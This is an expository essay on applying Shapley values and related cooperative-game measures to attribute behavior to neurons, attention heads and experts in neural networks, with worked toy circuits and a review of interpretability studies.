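# Cooperative-game values for attributing behavior to interacting parts of a neural network

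## Network components as players in a cooperative game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a number for every group of them, which measures what that group achieves without the others. Cooperative game theory studies how to divide what all the players achieve together, given that some need each other and some could replace each other. Machine-learning researchers use its solutions, especially the Shapley value, to measure how much each input to a model contributed to a prediction. The same approach works inside a model, where the players are parts of the network and together produce a behavior such as completing a sentence correctly. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* by Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), for example, the players are the neurons of a small digit classifier, the filters of a face generator, or the 256 "experts" (sub-networks that a router switches between)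 of the language model Mixtral 8x7B.

Unlike the inputs to a network, some of its components compute their output from the output of others, and some take over when others fail. A rule for dividing credit that seems fair among the pixels of an image can therefore give strange results among components.

### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers, each working on numbers that earlier layers produced. Its smallest unit is the neuron, which adds up its inputs with learned weights, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each. Each of its layers consists of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each token's vector separately, and attention heads, which move information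 between tokens. At each position, a head computes a weight for every token so far and brings over a mix of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. A head "attends to" the tokens it gives large weights.

The residual stream connects the network's components. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs. A final matrix turns the stream at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

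Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one head's term and leave the others unchanged. Every later layer reads this sum, so any head can in principle affect any head in a later layer. In practice, two heads may write to different parts of the vector space and never interact, so researchers have to find the actual connections by experiment.

Here, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can switch off separately, such as a neuron, a filter, an attention head, or a feature direction (a direction in activation space that stands for a concept).

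### Switching a component off

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a stand-in and running the rest of the network as usual. The stand-in is necessary because, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no null value for a component's output.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is the simplest choice but the hardest to defend, since there is no reason to treat zero as a neutral state for a component. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that it gave noisy results, and suspect that later parts of the network rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary but still uses it for its main experiments, with a second run under mean ablation as a check.

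Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input, chosen either at random or to differ from the original in a single respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give an example of the deliberate choice using the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Researchers can locate the parts that process the landmark by substituting outputs from "The Louvre is in", and the parts that process the language by substituting outputs from an Italian version of the sentence. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing the output with the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

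These stand-ins remove different information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and keep the information that is constant. Wang and colleagues were studying sentences in which one of two names occurs twice. Averaging over such sentences would have kept the information that a name is repeated, so they averaged over sentences with three different names, which preserves the grammar but removes the repetition.

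A stand-in can also do harm by inserting false information. Li and Janson call this *spoofing* and distinguish it from *deletion*, the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing may make the network treat the input as a different one, or may create a combination of signals that no training input ever produced. Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete everything specific to the input, so if one of them hurts performance more than the best constant would, the excess comes from spoofing.

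The stand-in is therefore part of the definition of what a study measures. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, say that it "defines the estimand", meaning the quantity being estimated. Two studies that ablate the same heads on the same prompts but use different stand-ins define different games, so their scores measure different quantities. Those scores can differ widely. When *Through the Looking Glass* kept only a circuit and replaced everything else, 33 percent of predictions survived with zeros as the stand-in and 3 percent with resampling.

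The definition also says to "run the rest of the network as usual", so after an ablation every later component recomputes its output from the altered stream. The resulting change in behavior is the component's *total effect*. *Successor Heads* (2023) distinguishes this from the *direct effect*, which researchers measure by swapping only the head's own term in the final sum, so that no later component can respond. Wang and colleagues use both kinds of experiment. Their path patching freezes the other heads at their original outputs to isolate one connection. Elsewhere they patch a whole group of heads and let everything after it recompute, because the later heads that write the answer depend on the earlier ones.

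The games considered here let the whole network recompute when components are turned off. A component therefore counts as intact if it performs its usual computation on whatever input it receives, even if that input includes a replacement for the output of a component that is off.

### From ablations to a value function

Suppose a researcher picks n components as players. A coalition S is a set of players that stay intact while all the other players are ablated. The value function v assigns each coalition the network's behavior score when, among the players, only those in S are intact. This score is usually an average over many prompts. The marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in score when i joins.

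Components that are not players stay active in every coalition. If the players are attention heads, the MLPs still run even in the empty coalition, so v(∅) need not be zero. The total to divide among the players is the full network's score minus v(∅). A rule satisfies the *efficiency* axiom if its shares add up to exactly this total.

Each player is either on or off, so a game with n players has 2ⁿ coalitions. Aghilar and colleagues ran all 1,024 coalitions of ten attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small. A game among all 144 of the model's heads would have about 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions.

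Choosing the value function v and choosing a rule to divide it are separate decisions. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorted 26 methods for explaining predictions by how they remove inputs, what behavior they measure and how they summarize each input's influence. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) go further and argue that no rule can repair a badly chosen value function, and that the axioms cited for the Shapley value govern only the division. They conclude that the value function is the more important choice. Their first claim seems right, and it applies to components as much as to inputs. If the stand-in for a removed component mostly spoofs, even a fair rule will divide up the effects of spoofing.

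### The IOI circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that its discoverers say carries out one behavior. The standard example is the circuit Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small for *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Alice", the name that occurs once.

Their score is the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one ("Alice" minus "Bob"). A positive score means the model gives the right name a higher probability. Across 100,000 such sentences, the score averaged 3.56 and was positive in 99.3 percent of them. A head that raises both logits equally doesn't change the score.

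The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before it was "Bob" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "Bob", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "Bob", use the previous-token record to produce the same signal by another route |
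| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up that signal and turn the name movers away from "Bob" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Alice" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally; take over when the name movers are off |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Alice" and lower its logit |

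The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, Bob. The classes are listed roughly in the order they are wired. Previous-token heads feed induction heads, induction and duplicate-token heads feed S-inhibition heads, and these feed the name movers. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, recovered the same connections without ablation, by tracing credit backward through a single run of the model. For each connection, the expected feeder appeared in at least 95 percent of their traces. They also found that layer-0 components receive high credit on every prompt, whether or not the task is present, so high credit does not establish a causal effect.

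Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the behavior to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads changed what they wrote. Negative head 10.7, which had been lowering the logit difference, began to raise it. They guess that the cause is dropout, a training technique that disables random units and so favors networks that don't depend on any one unit. The backup heads are a loose class, made up of the eight otherwise unclassified heads whose effect after the ablation passed a threshold of 2 percent, and they do not all behave alike.

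Much of this work already fits the language of games. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it and measured the remaining logit difference, which is v(S) with the circuit as the coalition. It was 87 percent of the full model's score. Their players are pairs of a head and a token position, so a head can be on at one position and off at another. They never ablated MLPs in the main experiments. When they did so separately, the model did well without any single MLP except the first, but could not do the task at all when all the MLPs after the first were ablated together. Dividing credit among the heads can't measure this dependence, because the MLPs are on in every coalition.

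### The toy circuit and its dividends

A much smaller example is enough to show the difficulty. Head A feeds heads B and C, and either B or C is enough to produce the answer. One can think of A as an S-inhibition head, B as a name mover and C as its backup. The value function is

v(S) = 1 if S contains A together with B or C, and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

Although B is intact, v({B}) = 0 because B reads a stand-in instead of A's output and so has nothing useful to copy.

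Backups in real networks are less complete than the one in the toy circuit. Wang and colleagues think it unlikely that training would select for perfectly redundant modules, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a result in which backups compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect. The toy circuit's value function is also the same whether B and C both work all the time or C starts only when B stops, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

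Breaking v into *Harsanyi dividends*, also called Möbius coefficients, helps show which groups produce the score. The dividend of a coalition is the part of its value that no smaller coalition inside it accounts for. The empty coalition's dividend is the baseline v(∅), and every other coalition's dividend is its value minus the dividends of all its proper subsets, so the calculation goes from small coalitions to large ones. Equivalently, the dividend of a coalition S is the sum of the values of all its subsets with alternating signs, plus for S itself, minus for the subsets with one member fewer, plus for those with two fewer, and so on.

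| Coalition | v | Dividend | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | baseline |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 |
| AB | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 |
| AC | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 |
| BC | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 |
| ABC | 1 | −1 | 1 − (1 + 1 + 0) |

The remaining dividends are AB = 1, AC = 1 and ABC = −1. The first two reflect *synergy*, where two components together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. For example, A and B each score 0 alone, but the pair scores 1. The third dividend corrects a double count. With A intact, B and C each add 1 separately, but together they also add only 1. This is *redundancy*, where two components together add less than the sum of what each adds alone. It depends on A, because without A neither B nor C adds anything.

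If single components had the only nonzero dividends apart from the baseline, every marginal contribution of a component would equal its dividend. The Shapley value and its whole family of averages would then agree, as *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) notes. In the toy circuit, all the single dividends are zero. The entire score comes from groups, so any division of it has to specify how the members of a group share.

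The two scores that experimenters most often compute do not settle how to divide credit among A, B and C. The *leave-one-out score* is the drop in behavior when one component is ablated and all the others are intact. It is v(ABC) − v(BC) = 1 for A, v(ABC) − v(AC) = 0 for B, and likewise 0 for C. The *add-one-in score* is the gain when one component is restored and all the others are ablated, and it is 0 for every component. The scores for A differ even though both are computed from the same value function. Il Idrissi and colleagues may be right that the choice of v usually matters more than the choice of rule, but they had efficient rules in mind, whose scores always add up to the total value. Neither of these scores is efficient in general, though the leave-one-out scores happen to add up to 1 here. If A is kept permanently on and only B and C are players, B and C jointly score 1, but their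 leave-one-out scores are (0, 0) and their add-one-in scores are (1, 1).

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry for patching. When a component needs both of its inputs (an AND gate), breaking either input in a working run changes the output, but restoring only one in a broken run does not. When one input is enough (an OR gate), the pattern reverses. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes running both kinds of experiment and combining the results. Combining the game's two scores would not help with the toy circuit, which puts an OR behind an AND, because B and C get 0 on both. Patching can do better because it restores a component by pasting in an output saved from a healthy run. B's saved output was computed while A was working, so pasting it in is enough to restore the answer. In the game, B has to recompute its output from A's stand-in.

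A researcher who read (1, 0, 0) as a list of what the network could do without would delete B and C, and the network would no longer produce the answer. Using the add-one-in scores the same way, the researcher would delete A as well. Yet A, B and C jointly score 1. A is indispensable but achieves nothing alone, and B and C are each dispensable as long as the other remains. The question is how much of the joint score each component should receive.

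## The Shapley value applied to neurons and attention heads

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley listed conditions that a fair division of a joint score should meet and proved that exactly one rule, now called the Shapley value, meets them all. Researchers who apply it to networks often cite this uniqueness as their reason for choosing it, so it matters what each condition means for a neuron or an attention head.

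### Four axioms

*Efficiency*, as before, means that the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all players. Papers on networks often write the total as v(N) alone, which is correct only if the network scores 0 with every player off. A two-class classifier would still get about half its answers right by chance, and that accuracy can't be attributed to any component.

*Symmetry* means that two components receive equal shares if, for every coalition that contains neither, adding one gives the same score as adding the other. In the toy circuit, B and C meet this condition, so they must receive equal shares even if C is only a backup for B.

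Under the *null player* axiom, a component gets a value of zero if it never changes the score, whatever else is intact. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) gives the example of a neuron whose parameters are all zero. Few components meet this condition. In the full toy circuit, for example, ablating C doesn't change the score, but C isn't a null player because it adds 1 when only A is intact.

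*Additivity* requires that if v = v₁ + v₂, each component's share of v is its share of v₁ plus its share of v₂. Most behavior scores are averages over prompts, so a head's share of the average is the average of its shares on single prompts. Likewise, its share of the logit difference in the IOI task is its share of the "Alice" logit minus its share of the "Bob" logit. Ghorbani and Zou imagine several hospitals that use the same model but can't pool their patients' data. Each hospital could compute the neurons' shares on its own data, and the hospitals could then combine these shares. This wouldn't work for a score like accuracy on the worst-served group of patients, which is not a sum over patients.

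Shapley himself used only three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*. One of them combines efficiency and the null player condition by requiring that a set of players that accounts for the whole value of the game receive all of it.

### Why only one rule is left

The proof uses the Harsanyi dividends. In a simple game where the network scores c if every member of some group R is intact, and 0 otherwise, the axioms determine every component's share. Components outside R never change the score, so they get nothing. The members of R are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency each share is c/|R|.

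Every value function is a sum of such games, one for each group, with the group's dividend as c (plus the baseline v(∅), which nobody shares). By additivity, a component's share of v must then be the sum of its shares in all these games:

φᵢ(v) = Σ dividend(R) / |R|, summed over all groups R that contain i.

In other words, the members of each group split its dividend equally. An appendix to *Neuron Shapley* (2020) goes through this proof for neurons. Writing each dividend in terms of v and collecting terms gives the more familiar formula, an average over subsets:

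φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all coalitions S without i.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this quantity as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To form the coalition, one picks a size between 0 and n − 1, all equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size from the other players. Among GPT-2 small's 144 heads, most coalitions have around 72 members, but the Shapley value gives all coalitions of size 72 together the same weight as the single coalition of size 143. The add-one-in and leave-one-out scores therefore each have weight 1/n in the average.

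The Shapley value can also be defined by restoring ablated components one at a time. Starting with all n components ablated, we restore them in some order and credit each with the change in score when it is restored. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all n! orders. In any order the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the Shapley values do too, which is the efficiency property.

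Additivity is perhaps the least obvious of the four axioms, but the Shapley value can be derived without it. Replacing both additivity and the null player axiom with the requirement that a component's share depend only on its own marginal contributions still yields the Shapley value. The axioms also need not apply to every possible game. Neyman (1989) proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that it is enough to apply them to games built by adding and subtracting *subgames* of v. In a subgame some players stay off permanently, so for a network all of these games come from ablations of that same network. Whether the axioms suit components that feed one another is a separate question.

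### The toy circuit, order by order

The three heads can be added in six orders. In each order, the score rises from 0 to 1 when A and at least one of B and C are both present, and the head that was just added gets all the credit.

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
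| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The dividends give the same answer. AB has a dividend of 1, so A and B get 1/2 each, and AC likewise gives 1/2 each to A and C. ABC has a dividend of −1, which subtracts 1/3 from each head. A's total is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B and C get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each.

Unlike the leave-one-out scores (1, 0, 0), these shares show that B and C are involved. The shares also depend on which components are treated as players. If A is always on and only B and C are players, each gets 1/2, three times as much as before, although the network has not changed.

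### Lesion studies

An early use of the Shapley value on the parts of networks came from neuroscience, where researchers have long damaged brain regions to see what goes wrong. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004). The players are neurons or brain regions, and the score is performance on a task. They applied the method to a model of the neural circuit that controls swimming in lampreys, and to experiments in which researchers had switched off regions of cats' brains by cooling them.

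Laboratories can rarely test every combination of lesions. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, used published data on worms whose sensory neurons other researchers had destroyed by laser. Eight pairs of neurons give 256 combinations, and the data covered 31 of them. They trained a statistical model to predict the rest, and it explained 65 to 80 percent of the variance, depending on the chemical that attracted the worm. One pair, ASH, received a negative share, meaning that on average worms found the attractant better without it. This is consistent with other experiments, which had shown that ASH helps the worm avoid toxic chemicals.

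These studies are now mainly of historical interest for work on artificial networks, because a researcher can run any coalition and sample orders at random instead of predicting the results of missing experiments. Medical researchers still use the method. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (2025) treats 150 brain areas as players and adds another for the rest of the brain, in case something outside the chosen areas matters.

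*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022), from the same research tradition, shows how single ablations can mislead. Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 alone had almost no effect, yet cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Without that loop the neuron still sends signals, and the wrong signals may be worse than none. When they sampled 1,000 orders, neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value in the network. Single ablations also identified neurons 4 and −5 as hurting the network's performance, whereas the Shapley value identified neuron −4.

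### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou's advance in *Neuron Shapley* (2020) was scale: they applied the approach to networks with thousands of players. Ranking neurons this way was not new. A referee in the paper's published NeurIPS reviews pointed to papers from 2014 and 2018 that had used Shapley values to prune networks.

Their main example is Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The players are filters rather than single neurons. A filter detects one small pattern anywhere in an image and outputs a map of where it occurs, and Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters before its final layer. Ghorbani and Zou write of "zeroing out" a filter but actually use mean ablation, with averages taken over a set of validation images. The value function is accuracy. They used 25,000 images to estimate the values and another 25,000 to test the effect of removing filters.

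The full network classified 74 percent of the test images correctly. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. Most filters had values close to zero, and the top 100 were disproportionately in the early layers, which detect simple features like colors and stripes.

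The value function can be any score, so the same procedure can look for filters behind other behaviors. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet, a smaller network, to classify the gender of faces, then looked for filters with negative shares of accuracy on a demographically balanced set of photographs. Removing the worst of them raised accuracy on that set from 84.9 to 91.7 percent, and on Black women's faces from 54.7 to 81.9 percent. They also searched Inception-v3 for filters that help an attacker who adds invisible noise to images. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100 percent to 0.1 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 74 to 67 percent. They acknowledge that a new attack designed for the modified network would still work. The filters' values for the attack had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their values for accuracy, so a filter's importance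 depends on the score used to measure it.

### The truncated bandit algorithm

No one can run all the coalitions of 17,216 filters, so Ghorbani and Zou sample orderings of the filters. Plain sampling would still be too slow, so they stop running a network once it has broken down and stop sampling filters whose rank is already clear. The second idea comes from the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler has to find the best slot machines without wasting coins on the others. The algorithm looks for the top k = 100 filters and works as follows.

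1. Put every filter on a list of undecided filters and set its estimated value to zero.
2. Draw a random order of all the filters.
3. Start from the full network and ablate the filters one by one in that order. The drop in accuracy when a filter goes is one sample of its marginal contribution to the filters still intact. Only undecided filters need new samples.
4. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, treat the network as dead and record a contribution of zero for the filters that remain.
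5. Update the mean and variance of each undecided filter's samples, and compute a confidence interval around the mean.
6. Keep a filter on the list only if the 100th-largest estimate lies inside its interval, by more than a tolerance of 0.0001 at either end.
7. Draw a new order and repeat until the list is empty.

The published pseudocode is less clear than this, and one NeurIPS referee called it "unclear and/or wrong". Each sample requires the network's score before and after removing a filter, but the pseudocode doesn't compute the earlier score if the preceding filter is no longer on the list.

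Stopping early (step 4) makes more than 90 percent of the runs in each order unnecessary, because Inception-v3 breaks down once about 10 percent of its filters have been removed at random. The Shapley value gives all coalition sizes equal weight, but almost every size below nine-tenths of the network contributes practically nothing. The Shapley value of an Inception filter therefore mostly measures the filter's effect when only a small share of the other filters is missing.

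The confidence interval in step 5 extends on either side of the mean by

√(2 · variance · ln(2/δ) / t) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1)),

where t is the number of samples and δ the accepted probability of error. The second term doesn't depend on the variance at all. With δ = 0.05 it takes about 86,000 samples to bring that term down to 0.0001, however steady a filter's contribution is. This largely explains why plain sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter. With the bandit rule, most filters needed fewer than 10,000, because a wide interval is enough to rule out a filter far from the top 100. The average was 8.7 percent of the plain method's samples.

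Ghorbani and Zou made this comparison on SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters, rather than on Inception-v3. The fast estimates had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the slow ones, which is surprisingly high for an algorithm that stops measuring most filters early. They conclude that the intervals are too pessimistic. The close match supports the shortcut as a way to estimate the Shapley value, but doesn't show that the Shapley value is the right thing to estimate. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same sampling scheme to find the most important neurons in networks that learn one task after another.

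### Attention heads and experts

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, applied the method to XLM-R, a multilingual transformer language model with 144 attention heads. They trained it further, on English data only, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that heads specialized in one language interfere with other languages, so they looked for heads with negative Shapley values. The size of a gradient, a common alternative, can't identify these heads because it measures how sensitive the model is to a head without showing whether the head helps or harms. Their score was the model's accuracy on 512 examples in a given language minus its accuracy with all heads off.

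Removing the heads with negative values, between four and nine per language, raised accuracy by an average of 1.59 points over 15 languages. Chinese gained most (3.78 points) and Swahili least (0.37). One head in layer 6 had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. In part-of-speech tagging, a second task, removing 18 heads raised accuracy on Chinese from 50.2 to 62.6 percent. But removing 18 heads at random also raised it, to 55.3 percent, so the choice of heads explains only part of the gain.

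Held and Yang changed both shortcuts. Their bandit rule stops sampling a head as soon as its value is clearly positive, because they only wanted to find the harmful heads. They also cut off each order once fewer than half the heads remain, regardless of accuracy, to favor the effects that heads have in a mostly intact network. This second change alters the quantity being estimated, because it drops the small coalitions from the average and brings the result closer to a leave-one-out score.

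Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used the same estimator to compare grammatical constructions. For each of 67 constructions, they computed the Shapley values of all 144 heads in the language models BERT and RoBERTa, scoring each model by how often it picked the grammatical sentence of a pair. They then grouped constructions with similar values into ten clusters. Many clusters match categories that linguists use. One contains seven constructions about words like "ever", which need a negation or a question nearby, but it also includes irregular past participles. Removing the top ten heads for one construction reduced accuracy more on other constructions in its cluster than on those outside it.

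The package that Dixit and colleagues released in 2025 applies the lesion method to neurons, filters and experts. It also handles outputs with many numbers. Because Shapley values are additive, one can compute a separate value for each pixel of a generated face, and the result for one filter is itself an image that shows where the filter contributes. For Mixtral's 256 experts, they sampled 1,000 orders, which took just under nine days on one GPU. One expert in an early layer stood out because removing it lowered average accuracy by 16 percent from 87.8 percent, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference.

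They also tested the arithmetic values on a set of school math problems, where Mixtral scored about 65 percent. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values lowered accuracy by 14 percent, while removing the 40 with the highest brought it to zero. The effects were less consistent at the bottom of the ranking, where removing the lowest expert raised accuracy slightly but removing the lowest five lowered it by 4 percent on average.

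### What removal tests can show

All of these studies of filters, heads and experts support their values by removing the highest- or lowest-ranked components and measuring the damage. Ghorbani and Zou's result is strong evidence that their top 20 filters matter, especially since removing 20 random filters made no difference. However, the test measures only v(N without the top 20), so any rule that ranks the same 20 filters highest passes equally well, whatever shares it gives to them or to the other 17,196. In the toy circuit, the Shapley shares (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), the leave-one-out scores (1, 0, 0) and an invented division like (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) all rank A first, so the test removes A in each case and the score falls to 0. A NeurIPS referee found it strange to estimate values for individual filters from so many coalitions and then test them by removing one set. If the aim is to find a critical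 set, there may be more direct ways to do it.

Even exact Shapley values can do worse on such a test than another ranking. Suppose that head D adds 0.4 to the score on its own, and that either of heads E and F is enough to add another 0.6. The Shapley values are 0.4 for D and 0.3 each for E and F. Removing the top two, D and either E or F, leaves a score of 0.6, while removing E and F leaves only 0.4. A ranking that put E and F first would therefore do better on the test, although it would violate the axioms.

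Held and Yang's results suggest that this is a practical problem too. They removed heads in order of value, lowest first, and compared their cut-off estimator with plain sampling of the Shapley value. Pruning with their estimator preserved 1.6 points more accuracy on average, and 15.1 points more when 44 percent of the heads were left. Noise in the plain estimates may account for some of the gap. Still, their estimator deliberately departs from the Shapley value, so success at pruning is poor evidence that a method assigns credit as the axioms require.

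Comparisons with rival methods also test only the ranking of filters, not their shares. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou had to remove 30 filters by Shapley value to reduce Inception-v3 to guessing, and twice as many by *neuron conductance*, a gradient-based score. This comparison was uneven because, as a referee noted, they had computed the Shapley values from 25,000 images and conductance from 100, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's thousand classes. A fairer comparison used 25 images for both methods and a single class, carousels. Removing the top ten filters cut accuracy on carousels to 20 percent with the Shapley value and to 64 percent with conductance, so the Shapley value seems better at finding critical filters.

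Low values are harder to interpret than high ones. A component with a value of zero need not be a null player, though every null player gets zero, as the referee also points out. Dixit and colleagues warn that redundancy between two units doesn't show in their individual values. Ghorbani and Zou illustrate interactions with two neurons that help when both are present or both absent, and do harm when only one is present. If the network scores 1 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, adding the first neuron lowers the score by 1 and adding the second raises it by 1, whichever order they are added in. Averaged over the two orders, both neurons get zero, although ablating either one alone would drop the score from 1 to 0.

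## Why wiring makes Shapley values hard to read

The arithmetic behind the misleading zeros at the end of the last section was correct. The axioms can produce such results whenever components depend on one another, as three small wiring patterns show: a chain in which every part is necessary, a group of backups, and a part that suppresses another.

Most published criticism of the Shapley value in machine learning concerns a model's inputs, not its components, but many of the objections carry over because the games have the same form. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) contains the fullest set of objections.

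### Chains

Suppose a behavior needs m + 1 components, each feeding the next, and the network scores 1 if all of them are intact and 0 otherwise. The score rises only when we restore the last missing component, whatever the order. Each component is restored last in the same number of orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/(m + 1).

Suppose a simplified IOI circuit has three players, the duplicate-token heads, the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and all three are necessary. Each gets 1/3. If we instead count the four S-inhibition heads separately, and each of them is also necessary, the game has six players with 1/6 each. Although the network is the same, the name movers' share has halved and the S-inhibition heads' combined share has doubled.

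Any two parts of a chain are interchangeable in the value function, which doesn't show which part feeds which or how much computation each one does. The symmetry axiom therefore makes their shares equal, and the efficiency axiom fixes their size. Kumar and colleagues find the same result for a model that multiplies its inputs together. If the d inputs are independent and average zero, each gets exactly 1/d of the output, even if one is far larger than the rest.

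Choosing players to match the question makes shares comparable within a single game whose players are all of a similar kind. Someone deciding which head to edit, for example, can use heads as players and compare their shares. This doesn't help a reader compare a share of 0.3 for a head in one paper with 0.1 in another, or interpret a study that mixes single heads with whole MLP layers. The question also doesn't always determine which players to use. Kumar and colleagues imagine a model with a sensitive input and a harmless one that is perfectly correlated with it. Two fairness audits of this model could report different figures, depending on whether they count both inputs as players.

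### Backups

In the toy circuit, heads B and C can each finish A's work. Suppose there are k such backups instead of two. If the heads arrive in random order, A gets the credit unless it comes before all the backups, so its share is k/(k + 1). A given backup gets the credit only if A comes first and that backup second, which has probability 1/(k + 1) × 1/k.

| Backups (k) | Share of A | Share of each backup | All backups together |
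|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 11/12 | 1/132 | 1/12 |

The last row has as many backups as the IOI circuit has name movers and backup name movers, though the real heads are not interchangeable. Adding a spare changes every part's share, even though the intact network behaves the same. When C joins A and B, B loses 1/3, C gets 1/6, and A gains the remaining 1/6. In the chain, by contrast, dividing the other parts more finely lowered A's share. A's share therefore depends on how many other players there are and how they are arranged, as well as on what A does.

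Efficiency keeps the total at 1, so an added player's share has to come from the other players, and symmetry gives the spare the same share as the original. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formula for a duplicated input, and the toy circuit is a special case of it. If C isn't a player, B's share is 1/2. With C included, B's share is 1/6, and the combined share of B and C is 1/3.

This change in the shares seems right for pruning, because the spare has made B, but not A, easier to replace. But B's share combines what B does with how many other heads could do it, and a reader can't separate the two. A head with a share of 1/132 might be the only head doing its job in the intact network.

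Kumar and colleagues also object to averaging marginal contributions. Each contribution is a separate comparison between the network with i and S and the network with S alone, and people find some of these comparisons more informative than others. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. Lipton argued that people prefer the temperature as an explanation because it is necessary and neither mutation is. The example has the same structure as the toy circuit, with temperature as A. The Shapley value gives temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. It therefore ranks temperature first, as Lipton would, so the example is less damaging to the Shapley value than Kumar and colleagues suggest.

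*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) makes a related complaint, that misleading Shapley values come partly from sets of inputs that should not count at all. This complaint has more force for networks. In four of the toy circuit's six orders, B or C is added before A and has to run on a stand-in for A's output. One remedy is to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. A drawback, which Kumar and colleagues raise when discussing this remedy for inputs, is that the result then depends on how much the researcher already knows about the causes.

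### Suppression

Some heads lower the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict, a behavior called *copy suppression*. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit are an example. A head that only lowers the score gets a negative Shapley value, which is easy to read. The value is harder to read when a head raises the score in some coalitions and lowers it in others. Head 10.7, for example, began to raise the logit difference once Wang and colleagues had ablated the name movers.

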